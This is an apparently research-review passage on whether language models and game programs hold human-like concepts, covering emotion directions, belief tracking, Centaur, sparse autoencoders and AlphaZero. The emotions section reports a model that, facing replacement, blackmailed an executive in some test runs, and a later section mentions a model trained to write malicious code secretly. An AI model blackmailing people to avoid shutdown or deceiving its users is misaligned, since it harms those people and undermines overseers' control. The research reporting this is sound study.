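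It is less clear that the model has the human concept of belief. The prompt states that characters form beliefs only by doing something or seeing it done, and nobody in the stories lies, forgets or jumps to a conclusion, so a record of who saw what is enough to answer every question. Such a record would not be enough to predict a jealous husband's belief in an affair that never happened. Prakash and colleagues found preliminary evidence of the same mechanism in BigToM, an existing set of stories about true and false beliefs, but could not repeat all of their experiments on it.

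### Emotions

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, where they work. They chose 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories about each. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories about it and subtracted the average over all emotions, which gave a direction for that emotion. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text.

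These directions respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reported that a dose of Tylenol had taken away all their pain and asked for help getting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made the "terrified" direction much more active in the later layers, although the user still sounded happy.

Two dimensions account for about 41 per cent of the variation among the 171 directions. The first corresponds roughly to how pleasant an emotion is and the second to how intense it is. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the dimensions correlated with those ratings at 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for intensity. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising and expect that even a simple embedding of the emotion words might show a similar structure.

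The other 59 per cent also matters. Terror and rage are both unpleasant and intense, but a terrified person is more likely to run away and an enraged one to attack. A system that kept only the two main dimensions could judge most people's moods fairly well and still make serious mistakes about what they will do.

The model also has to track whose emotion is whose. Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of directions for the speaker's emotions and another, nearly orthogonal set for the other person's. The model uses the same two sets whether the speakers are a user and an assistant or two unnamed people. This uses less capacity than a separate set for every character would.

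Researchers found no good evidence that the language model they studied continuously represents a character's emotional state. They trained a probe to recognise 15 emotions in dialogues, including some in which a character hid what they felt. It identified hidden emotions correctly 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most strongly had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The model may instead look up a character's emotion when it becomes relevant, much as Llama does with beliefs. For example, the "calm" direction became active again when a text mentioned a calm friend for a second time.

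The emotion directions also affect what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and scored each activity by how often the model preferred it, using the Elo system from chess. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, a 212-point gain would raise the chance of the model choosing an activity from 50 per cent to about 77 per cent.

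Another test had an earlier version of the model act as a company's assistant. It learned from emails that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The model blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" direction raised this rate substantially, while strengthening "calm" lowered it. The researchers stress that this does not imply that the model feels anything. The results do show that a concept learned from text about people can influence a system's behaviour, and that an accurate concept of a human emotion can make that behaviour worse.

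### Moral judgements

Traits and values should last longer than emotions. A loyal person is usually loyal even when nothing tests their loyalty. This makes traits and values harder to find in a model that represents people's states mainly when those states are relevant to the next few words.

Wynn and colleagues test whether shared concepts would help a system learn moral values. In the simplest version of their experiments, an agent repeatedly chooses from 50 imaginary actions, ten of which are available at a time, and receives a reward based on the chosen action's moral score. It also has a table of how similar the actions are. If the table lists lying to a friend and lying to a colleague as similar, the agent can learn from a bad result with one that the other is probably bad too.

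Wynn and colleagues then replaced more and more of the scores used to build the table with random ones. The closer the table was to the original, the fewer immoral actions the agent took, with a correlation of −0.80 for one type of agent. Once the table was wrong enough, the agent did worse than one that ignored similarity.

However, they calculated the similarities from the moral scores that the agent had to learn. For example, saving a life scores 3 and walking a neighbour's dog scores 1, so their similarity is 6 minus the difference between the scores, or 4. An accurate similarity table therefore already contains most of the information needed to work out those scores. A second set of experiments avoided this problem by asking people to rate the morality and similarity of 50 written actions. Language models whose similarity judgements were closer to people's again learned faster. The experiments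 don't show where a model represents moral values or how many dimensions this requires.

### Predicting what people choose

A system might predict people well without using concepts like theirs. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) describes Centaur, a language model further trained on the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which over 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Centaur consistently outperformed established models of human thinking, including on new participants and some new kinds of task.

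It is hard to say how close this comes to the best possible prediction. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) considers a game called the two-step task. A player chooses between two trains, each of which usually goes to its own town but occasionally to the other one, and looks for a prize wherever the train stops. The chance of a prize in each place changes over time, so no choice is always correct. Unlike an exam, the task therefore gives no human score to compare with Centaur's.

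Centaur's average error on this task is 0.51, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice a person made. If the logarithms are natural, this corresponds to a typical probability of about 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing between two options. Much of this error may come from randomness in people's choices, which no model could predict.

Critics object that some of Centaur's behaviour isn't human. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, tests by Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's. O'Grady (2025) reports criticism that it recalls too many digits and responds at superhuman speed. Here the system has too much capacity. People forget, so a model that remembers everything must learn to imitate forgetting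 to behave like them.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the input to the model Centaur to test whether it understands its tasks or relies on statistical cues in the data. They argue that the model is fundamentally limited in understanding instructions. If people tend to repeat their last choice, for example, a model could do well on many experiments without representing what they were trying to achieve.

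*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour, not thought, because it doesn't specify a mechanism by which people make choices. The paper predicts that such a model would fit almost any data with some statistical regularity, including data that did not come from people. This is a strong objection to treating accurate prediction as proof that a model has human concepts, although it doesn't show that Centaur lacks them.

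One of the Centaur team's own experiments shows that a model can predict people's choices better than a rule that explains them. Participants chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. Another language model generated the explanation that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers scored this rule on a scale that rewards accuracy and penalises complexity, where lower is better. The rule scored 181.7, while Centaur scored 72.5.

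The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A revised rule, which blends the number of ratings with the reliability of the experts, scored 71.7. A rule that can be described in a few lines therefore predicted these choices as well as a very large network did. Centaur helped the researchers find the rule, but its accuracy alone didn't show whether the network contained anything like that rule.

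### The average person and the individual

Suppose 80 per cent of a town's retired people support a new bypass, and a system knows only that each person is retired. If it always predicts support, it will be right 80 per cent of the time, but its simulated retired people will all agree. If it instead answers "support" at random 80 per cent of the time, it will reproduce the split in the group but be right about individuals only 68 per cent of the time. A system trained only to give the most accurate single answer will therefore make the group look more uniform than it is.

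Wang and colleagues (2025) report that language models portray members of a demographic group as more alike than they are. A short profile can summarize a group well but describe its individual members poorly.

A model can also reproduce the variety in a group without representing each individual correctly. In the game with the trains, a player may win a prize after a train goes to a town it rarely visits. Some people take the same train again because it led to a win. Others switch, because the other train usually goes to that town. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* quotes results indicating that when Centaur plays the game itself, its runs include both strategies, and mixtures of them, in much the same proportions as people's. But a simulation could match these proportions perfectly and still assign the wrong strategy to most of the individuals it was meant to represent.

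Simulations of particular people need a different baseline, which researchers can measure by asking each person the same questions twice, some weeks apart. If someone repeats 85 per cent of their answers, a simulation that matches 85 per cent of the first set is as accurate as the person's own later answers. But a simulation could reach this score mostly on questions where nearly everyone agrees, so a fair test would also measure its accuracy on questions where the person differs from similar people.

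### Capacity, data or later training

AI systems usually have no way to learn how each person would answer a question, and this is a more likely reason for losing individual differences than a lack of storage. If a system has already stored the fact that 80 per cent of a group gives a certain answer, recording one member's answer takes about 0.72 bits on average. A hundred unrelated questions of this kind take 72 bits, or 20 parameters at the rate Morris and colleagues measured.

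Centaur's developers note that its training data largely leave out how individuals differ, such as in age, personality and socioeconomic status, and that most participants come from Western, educated and fairly rich societies. No amount of capacity would let a model learn how personality affects choices from data that don't include personality. Centaur can still pick up some of a person's habits from their earlier choices in the same experiment.

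Invented data can also remove differences. Chen and colleagues dropped their non-binary category because the language models that wrote the conversations confused non-binary gender with sexual orientation, which made the probes unreliable.

Prakash and colleagues tested many models on the belief-tracking stories, which allows a more direct comparison of size and training. The table gives some of their results. The first column covers stories in which neither character is aware of the other's actions, and the second covers stories that state who can see whom.

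| Model | Correct, no visibility | Correct, stated visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.0% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.8% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.9% | 8.5% |
| Gemma-3-27b-it | 52.7% | 38.8% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95.2% | 92.3% |

The two Qwen models are the same size, so the large difference between them comes from the later training that turned the first into the second. Some of that training may have taught the model to follow the prompt's rules rather than anything about beliefs. Size also seems to matter, since the larger Llama model does far better than the smaller one. But the smaller Llama's failures can't be due simply to having too few parameters, because a Qwen model with even fewer succeeds on most of the same stories. Greater size may make the method easier to learn without being necessary.

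The evidence on differences within groups is less clear. Chen and colleagues studied only one model, so their results can't show whether its lower accuracy for women comes from the original training data, the later chat training or the invented conversations used to train the probes. To separate these causes, researchers would need to train models of several sizes on the same data, with and without records of individuals, and test each model before and after chat training.

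### What people would value on reflection

All of these studies check a model against what people say, choose or feel now. It is harder to test whether a model represents what someone would value after learning more and thinking it over, because there is usually no record to compare with.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, analyse the simpler problem of inferring a person's present values when that person misjudges what an AI system has done. In one early experiment, a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. A system that knew the evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball could conclude that they liked grasping, not hovering.

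In their model, a person cares about a set of features. The value of a course of events is

G = Σ λᵢRᵢ

where λᵢ is how strongly feature i is present and Rᵢ is how much the person likes it. The person's feedback is Σ εᵢRᵢ, where εᵢ is how strongly they believe the feature to be present. The task is to work out each Rᵢ from the feedback.

Suppose the features are honesty and politeness, and every answer an evaluator sees seems equally honest and polite. The feedback then reveals only the sum of the values the evaluator places on the two features. If the sum is 4, the evaluator might care only about honesty, only about politeness or about both. More examples of the same kind won't show which, but a single answer that seems honest and rude would. Lang and Forré prove that this kind of ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the examples together cover all the mixtures of features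 that can occur.

Lang and Forré show that a system's features can differ from a person's and still be sufficient if a linear map turns them into the person's features in a way that fits the person's beliefs about the examples. For instance, a system might have no variable for "honest" but have one for stating falsehoods and another for leaving out relevant facts. A weighted sum of the two would then give the human concept. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from the internal representations of existing AI systems, but they offer this as a preliminary proposal and have not tested it.

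This framework treats a person's values as fixed, so it does not cover reflection. Lang and Forré point out that people may not have full access to their own values, but someone who thinks hard about a question can also change their mind or begin to care about something they had never considered. To test whether a model can predict such changes, researchers would need people's answers from before and after a long period of study and discussion. A model that saw only the earlier answers would have to predict the later ones better than a rule that assumes nobody changes their mind. Even then, if a person's conclusions depended on which arguments they heard first, they could come to hold different values on reflection, and predicting one outcome accurately would not make it the right one.

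## What interpretability methods have recovered from language models

A probe can only test for a concept that researchers have already named, such as "desperate" or "first drink". Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without a list of concepts, using only the network's activations, and then try to work out what each direction in its dictionary represents. If the directions match human concepts, that is evidence that the network represents the world much as people do. If they don't, either the network's concepts differ from human ones or the autoencoder is a poor tool for finding them.

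### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder takes the activations of one layer and computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary. Each strength is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the activations. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has activations, so many combinations of entries can rebuild the same activations, and training has to favour those that use few entries.

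Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, do this by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

where x is the original list of activations, x̂ is the rebuilt list, fᵢ is the strength of entry i, ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of its direction and λ is the price of using entries. The squared difference between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error.

Suppose a layer has two activations, and the dictionary has three directions of length 1: "bridge" at (1, 0), "fog" at (0, 1) and "Golden Gate Bridge" at (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3.2, 4.1) equal 3.2 times "bridge" plus 4.1 times "fog". They are also close to 5.2 times "Golden Gate Bridge", which gives (3.12, 4.16) and a squared error of 0.01. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.73 with two entries and 0.53 with one, so training favours the single entry although it is slightly less accurate.

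The penalty also makes every strength a little too low, because a strength of 5.15 is penalized slightly less than one of 5.2. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest entries for each token. They accept that using the same number for every token is probably not ideal. For example, a comma may need fewer entries than the name of a city.

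Neither method labels the entries, so researchers usually read the passages in which an entry is most active and write a label for it, or have a language model do so. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score how well passages matched a label, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clear match. This tests whether the concept is present when the entry is active, but it doesn't detect passages where the concept is present and the entry is inactive.

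### The dictionaries of 2024

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model released in March 2024. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and the activations rebuilt from them explained at least 65 per cent of the variance of the originals.

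One entry responded to both descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Many others each responded to a concept in several languages. There were entries for sarcasm, sycophancy and deception, and some that responded to both insecure code and general discussions of computer security. Changing an entry's strength could change the model's output in ways that fitted the entry's label. Shi and colleagues point out that the researchers tuned these changes by hand and published selected successes. Templeton and colleagues themselves warn against reading too much into an entry for deception, because a model can represent lying without lying.

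The size of a dictionary doesn't measure how many concepts the model has. In the largest dictionary, 65 per cent of the entries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that were. Rarer concepts seemed to get their own entries only in larger dictionaries, and Templeton and colleagues expected their collection to be far from complete.

At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Only 7 per cent of its entries were inactive. To test how much of the model's information the dictionary preserved, they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted text.

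When GPT-4 runs on activations rebuilt from the dictionary, it predicts text as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-4 would. Gao and colleagues preferred this measure to a common alternative, the share of the performance GPT-4 loses when the same activations are set to zero that the dictionary recovers. The dictionary recovered 98.2 per cent, but zeroing the activations does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores highly.

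An invented example shows that the two figures are compatible. Suppose GPT-4's prediction error is 2.0, and it rises to 2.1 when the dictionary's reconstructions replace the original activations and to 7.5 when zeros replace them. The dictionary then recovers 5.4 of the 5.5 points lost with zeros, or 98.2 per cent. But error falls slowly as training compute increases, so a similar model trained with a tenth of the compute might also have an error of 2.1. By that measure, using the reconstructions cancels the benefit of nine tenths of the training compute.

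The figure would be the same whether the dictionary was missing many rare concepts or represented most concepts slightly wrongly, so it doesn't mean that the dictionary contains 10 per cent of GPT-4's concepts.

### Whether recognisable entries show shared concepts

Both sets of results were new when Wentworth published *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* in June 2024. One reader argued in the comments that Anthropic and OpenAI had mostly found obvious natural abstractions, and called this "pretty conclusive evidence" against the view that AI systems think in alien concepts. This did not surprise the reader, since the models had learned to predict text written by people. The reader added that an AI system could also have many additional concepts without causing a problem, as long as human concepts had fairly short descriptions in the system's terms.

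Leo Gao, the first author of the GPT-4 work, replied that many people were greatly overrating how explainable the entries were. He considers an entry explainable only if people can follow some procedure that predicts when it is and isn't active. His example was a neuron in GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, that seemed to respond to the word "stop" but really responded to phrases such as "don't stop" and "won't stop". If a text contains "stop" 100 times, eight of them in such phrases, someone who reads only the eight passages that activate the neuron will think the label "stop" fits perfectly. But the label would also lead them to expect activations at the other 92 uses, where the neuron is inactive.

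Gao added that an entry's strongest activations often fit a label well while its weaker ones don't. Some entries activate only in a certain context, such as financial news, but on seemingly random words within it. He expected these problems to worsen as dictionaries grow and their entries become more specific.

He proposed calculating each entry's strength from its label alone, rebuilding the model's activations from those strengths and measuring how well the model then predicts text. He expected nearly all existing autoencoders to do terribly. Gao and colleagues had tried a simple version on GPT-2 small, in which a program described each entry by the short word sequences that activate it. For one entry, 97 per cent of the predicted activations were correct, but the description predicted only 56 per cent of the activations that occurred. For another, the figures were 6 and 5 per cent. Such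 simple descriptions can't express most human concepts, so a better explanation might have predicted the second entry's activations more accurately.

Another commenter considered the results weak evidence either way, partly because the entries don't obviously match human concepts faithfully and robustly. The reader agreed that the results didn't settle the matter, but maintained that an utterly alien system would not produce results like these. The model related the Golden Gate Bridge to Alcatraz, San Francisco, other bridges and tourist destinations, much as a person would. Someone else replied that finding some overlap is very far from showing that the concepts needed to control AI systems match human ones.

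The results count against Yudkowsky's 2022 claim that very little in such a model would translate into human terms. They don't conflict with his more detailed 2024 view, in which he expects the largest differences in reflective concepts. A bridge is one of the easiest concepts to translate. A label that is right only about an entry's strongest activations isn't yet a faithful translation of that entry, even in familiar text.

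### Split, absorbed and unstable entries

Later work has given more reasons to doubt that each entry is one of the model's concepts. A larger dictionary often replaces one entry with several narrower ones, which researchers call splitting. These might be finer concepts that the model uses, or they might be a product of the training objective. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Makelov and colleagues (2025) generated data from two clusters of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 entries achieved a better combination of error and penalty than the best dictionary with two entries.

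Absorption is a subtler problem, in which the dictionary entry for "starts with S" can be inactive on "short" even though the model represents the letter there. The model might represent "short" with two directions at right angles, one for the initial letter and one for the word. Using a separate entry for each, both with strength 1, gives a penalty of 2 (before multiplying by λ). The sum of the two directions has a length of about 1.41, so a single entry for the sum rebuilds the same activations with a penalty of only 1.41, and training favours it.

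Chanin and colleagues (2025) found this case in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. An entry that detected most words starting with S did not activate on "short". An entry for the word itself activated instead. Removing that entry greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, while removing any other entry had little effect. In a wider set of dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 35 per cent and were higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. These rates come from a single spelling task and depend on thresholds the researchers chose.

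Absorption could mislead someone who uses an entry for deception to detect deceptive content. The entry might respond to most lies but not to forged invoices, because a separate entry for forged invoices also carries the direction for deception. The person would then miss the forgery even though the model represents it as deceptive.

Training the same autoencoder again from a different random start can also produce different entries. In an experiment by Leask and colleagues (2025), 94 per cent of the entries in one dictionary had a match in another, but matching entries could be up to 46 degrees apart. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the entries that reappear carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text. Those that don't reappear mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. As a group, though, they tend to cover the same part of the space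 each time, so two runs may represent the same information with different entries.

### Good scores from random directions

A dictionary that has found the model's own directions should score much better than one with random directions. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), whose results Shi and colleagues review, tested this by freezing a dictionary's directions at their random starting values and training the rest of the autoencoder normally. In other versions, they froze the encoder instead or let the directions move only a little. All these restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 on an automated test of how well labels predict activity, compared with 0.90 for normal dictionaries. At detecting a named concept from a single entry, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72.

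People can also find meaning in random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) gave annotators groups of sentences that scored highly on individual activations of the language model BERT. The annotators saw a pattern in 80 per cent of these groups, in 82 per cent of groups chosen using random directions, and in 14 per cent of groups of sentences picked at random. BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common. One activation received three confident but incompatible descriptions, each based on a different collection of text.

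These results show that a good score for labels is weak evidence that the dictionary's directions are ones the model itself uses. They don't suggest that the models lack human concepts, because Korznikov and colleagues used the same trained models in both conditions. Dictionaries with frozen random directions did much worse than normal ones on a more demanding test, in which researchers edited a few entries to try to control which person's name GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence.

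Artificial data provide a more direct check, because the true directions are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions. Two common types of autoencoder explained about 67 per cent of the variance but closely matched only three of the directions. A third type recovered almost all 3,200, so the results depend heavily on the autoencoder's design. When some directions occurred much more often than others, the first two types recovered 7 to 9 per cent of the total, nearly all among the most frequent. These autoencoders are therefore likely to miss concepts that matter to people but seldom appear in text.

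### The unexplained residue

The residue is the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to rebuild. Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated how it changes with dictionary size in Gemma 2 9B, and Shi and colleagues give their formula for the unexplained share of the variance as

0.186 + 2.708 × d^−0.317

where d is the number of entries. This gives about 31 per cent for a dictionary of 16,000 entries and 22 per cent for one of a million. However large the dictionary becomes, the share never falls below 18.6 per cent, although this limit is an extrapolation from smaller dictionaries.

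Some of the residue may be noise, but probably not all of it. Engels and colleagues could partly predict it from the original activations with a linear rule, and they found that large dictionaries mostly do poorly on the same passages as small ones. But the residue could be predictable without being meaningful to people.

Some information may be in a format that a dictionary of single directions captures poorly. Several language models represent the months of the year around a circle, with December next to January. Two numbers are enough to locate a month, but a dictionary may use a separate entry for each part of the circle. The labels "March" and "April" could then both be accurate without revealing that the model also represents the order of the months. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found something similar for years in Llama-3.1-8B, where some entries responded to particular decades and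 others to the last digit, so the list of entries didn't show the structure of a familiar concept.

The unexplained residue also affects what models do. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used a related kind of dictionary to trace how information flows through an 18-layer model from input to output. Even when the dictionary had 10 million entries, 39 per cent of the influence, weighted by strength, passed through the residue. Researchers who applied such methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the explanations satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

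The share of variance a dictionary explains is a poor guide to how much of the network's behaviour it explains. Braun and colleagues (2024) found that, at one point in a network, the direction with the most variance had no effect on the output beyond the first token. A dictionary trained to rebuild activations there had 593 entries for that direction, while one trained to preserve the network's output had two.

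### Turning activations into words

Other methods translate activations directly into words. A language model's final step converts the last layer's activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier layer's activations. It works well near the end of the model but less well earlier, because some layers represent the same thing in different directions. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, but the correction is trained to match the model's final output, so it tends to show the final prediction rather than the steps leading to it.

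Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to find what a model could put into words, whether or not it is about to. They measured how a small change in a layer's activations affects the model's final activations, both at the same token and at later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 texts. The lens then computes

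softmax(W norm(Jh))

where h is the layer's activations, J is the average effect, norm rescales the result, W gives each token a score and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Averaging over many texts shrinks effects that depend on a single context. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score of "soccer" by 2 in every text, while a push in another raises it by 10 in one text out of 1,000 and has no effect in the others. The averages are 2 and 0.01, so only the first direction counts as a general representation of "soccer".

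In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. As it copied the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens on a model trained to write malicious code, and it showed words such as "secretly" and "trick".

They estimate that at most about 25 of these word directions are meaningfully active at once, though they call the exact cut-off somewhat arbitrary. Specifying which 25 from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 330 bits. Combinations of these directions never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations.

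This small part has a large effect on the model's answers. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split its representation of each item into a part made from 16 word directions, which held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the first part for another item's put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder. Using the pure word directions raised the success rate from 59 to 88 per cent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, compares this small part to the thoughts that people can describe and use deliberately, as opposed to the unnoticed brain activity that adjusts their posture.

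The figure of 25 is not a limit on how many concepts a model can store or use. In another test, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked to supply the word, it correctly chose an adjective, but "adjective" didn't appear in the lens. The word did appear when the model was asked which part of speech came next in the same passage. The model can therefore use a grammatical property without having its name ready to report.

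The lens also works only for concepts that match a single token, which rules out concepts such as "informed consent", and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the model. More importantly, it can describe activations only with tokens from a vocabulary built for human text. If a model used a concept with no human name, the lens would show a few loosely related words or nothing useful, and a reader might mistake those words for a translation of the concept.

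Shi and colleagues know of no replication and note that outsiders can't inspect the Anthropic models used in the experiments. The blog post *J-Space* describes reproducing a small example on an open model, but this falls far short of repeating the swap tests.

### Why a concept may be missing

A dictionary may lack a human concept because the model doesn't have it or because the tool missed it. An entry that nobody can label may represent a concept that the model uses but people don't have.

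Board games help distinguish what a model fails to represent from what a tool fails to find, because researchers know the exact state of the board. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) studied models that had learned to predict the next move from written records of chess games. Shi and colleagues report that linear probes identified properties of the board with a score of 0.98, while individual entries in the best dictionaries scored 0.48. Dictionaries trained on a network with random weights scored 0.11. The trained model clearly represents the board, so most of the gap between 0.48 and 0.98 is a failure of the dictionaries.

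This result also means that imperfect dictionaries are not much evidence that AI systems use alien concepts. Wentworth expected that if they did, interpretability would find only loose correlations. But in chess, the dictionaries are unreliable even though a short linear rule translates the human concepts almost perfectly. In language models, too, simple methods that start with labelled examples beat dictionaries at detecting 500 named concepts.

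A weak probe is better evidence that the model lacks the concept. The chess study included 15 concepts from strategy, and probes scored below 0.95 on six of them. The dictionaries also did worst on those six. The model may represent these concepts poorly, along a curve, or in a different place. For example, in Gemma-2-2B, information about a word's first letter moves to the final token by layer 18, so a researcher who tested only the original word would wrongly conclude that the model had lost it. Before concluding that a concept is absent, researchers need to try other layers and more flexible probes, and check whether the model's behaviour depends on the concept.

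A probe can score well even on an untrained network. One probe on a randomly initialised chess model scored 0.89 at telling whether a player could still castle, because castling rights depend partly on how many moves have been played. A flexible probe may also score well by computing the concept from simpler information. Running the same probe on an untrained network shows how much of the score comes from the input and the probe alone.

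Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, suggests two requirements for saying that part of a model represents a concept. That part must be active for instances of the concept, and removing or changing it must affect the role that the concept plays in the model's predictions. He cites a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. In ordinary photographs, a snow detector could easily be mistaken for a wolf detector. Showing the network a wolf on grass, or editing the snow out of a picture, would reveal the mistake.

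Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. He thinks networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. One possible non-human concept is a texture that helps an image classifier but that people don't use.

A dictionary entry that nobody can label isn't enough to show that a model uses a concept that humans lack, since the entry may be one part of a concept split across several entries, or an accident of one training run. Better evidence would be a direction, or a group of directions, that reappears in several runs and changes the model's behaviour when researchers edit it, but whose activity no human description predicts.

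Researchers could then show people examples of when the feature is active and test them on new ones. If people soon learned to predict it and could explain it to others, it would have become a human concept by Freiesleben's definition, with a fairly short translation. If they were still guessing after thousands of examples, the translation might be very long, or the examples might have left out whatever the model was responding to.

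Of the three explanations, only the one that the model lacks the concept could mean it has too little capacity, and even then the cause might be the training data. If a model of the same size learns the concept when researchers add more examples of it to the data, the original model had enough capacity for it.

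## Whether human concepts fit less well as systems become more capable

Wentworth expects the ontologies of AI systems to become more alien as the systems become more powerful. A stronger system might lose human concepts, or represent them less accurately than a weaker one. Or it might keep them and add concepts that people lack. Added concepts would make the system harder to understand, but they wouldn't make human concepts fit worse unless they used capacity that the human ones needed. Board games are a good place to look for both effects because researchers have studied programs that play them far better than any person.

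### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human concepts inside it in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). They took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated the value of many concepts in each position, such as whether a player is in check or how freely the pieces can move. Some of the formulas came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and the researchers wrote another 116. They then trained linear probes for each concept at every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training.

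For many concepts, the probes did badly for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps and then improved quickly. In the trained network, their accuracy typically rose over the first ten of 20 layers and then levelled off. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the number of pieces on each side. The best-fitting weights were close to the values that chess teachers give the pieces. This is some of the best evidence for natural abstractions, since AlphaZero could not have copied these values from people.

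Some concepts became harder to predict from AlphaZero's activations as it improved. The activations predicted Stockfish's measure of threats increasingly well at first, then less well as training continued. Stockfish's measure of material, meaning the pieces each side has left, also became less predictable from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps.

This could be the drift that Wentworth expects, but a Stockfish formula only approximates a human concept. McGrath and colleagues examined the largest errors of their probe for Stockfish's total score. In all 12 cases where the probe favoured White much more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because another part of the program checks them, while AlphaZero's network probably has to account for some of them itself. A strong human player would also discount a queen that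 is about to be captured. A falling probe score can therefore mean that the network's concept has become better than the formula, although nobody has shown that this explains the result for threats.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues drew a more pessimistic conclusion from a chess model with 270 million parameters. Their probes recognised concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent by layer 15. They infer that a model becomes less human-like as it gets better at chess. But they compared layers within one model, and the later layers of any chess model have to turn an evaluation into a move, so they may lose concepts that earlier layers have already used. Testing whether greater capability makes models less human-like would require comparing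 models of different strengths.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the model on Chess960, in which the back-row pieces start in a random order. Probes trained on ordinary chess recognised a well-placed knight 72 per cent of the time in these games, compared with 84 per cent in ordinary chess. This suggests that the model's version of the concept depends partly on familiar positions. But the model plays Chess960 at closer to amateur level, so the result applies to a system working outside its competence rather than a superhuman one.

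### Chess concepts that people lacked

McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns they found in AlphaZero's later layers. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that the program has and people don't. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it also examines lines of play that it rejects. The researchers searched for a direction in its activations that scores the chosen line higher than the rejected ones and uses as few activations as possible. For example, if three activations are (4, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (2, 5, 1) in a rejected one, the direction (1, 0, 0) uses only the first activation and scores the lines 4 and 2.

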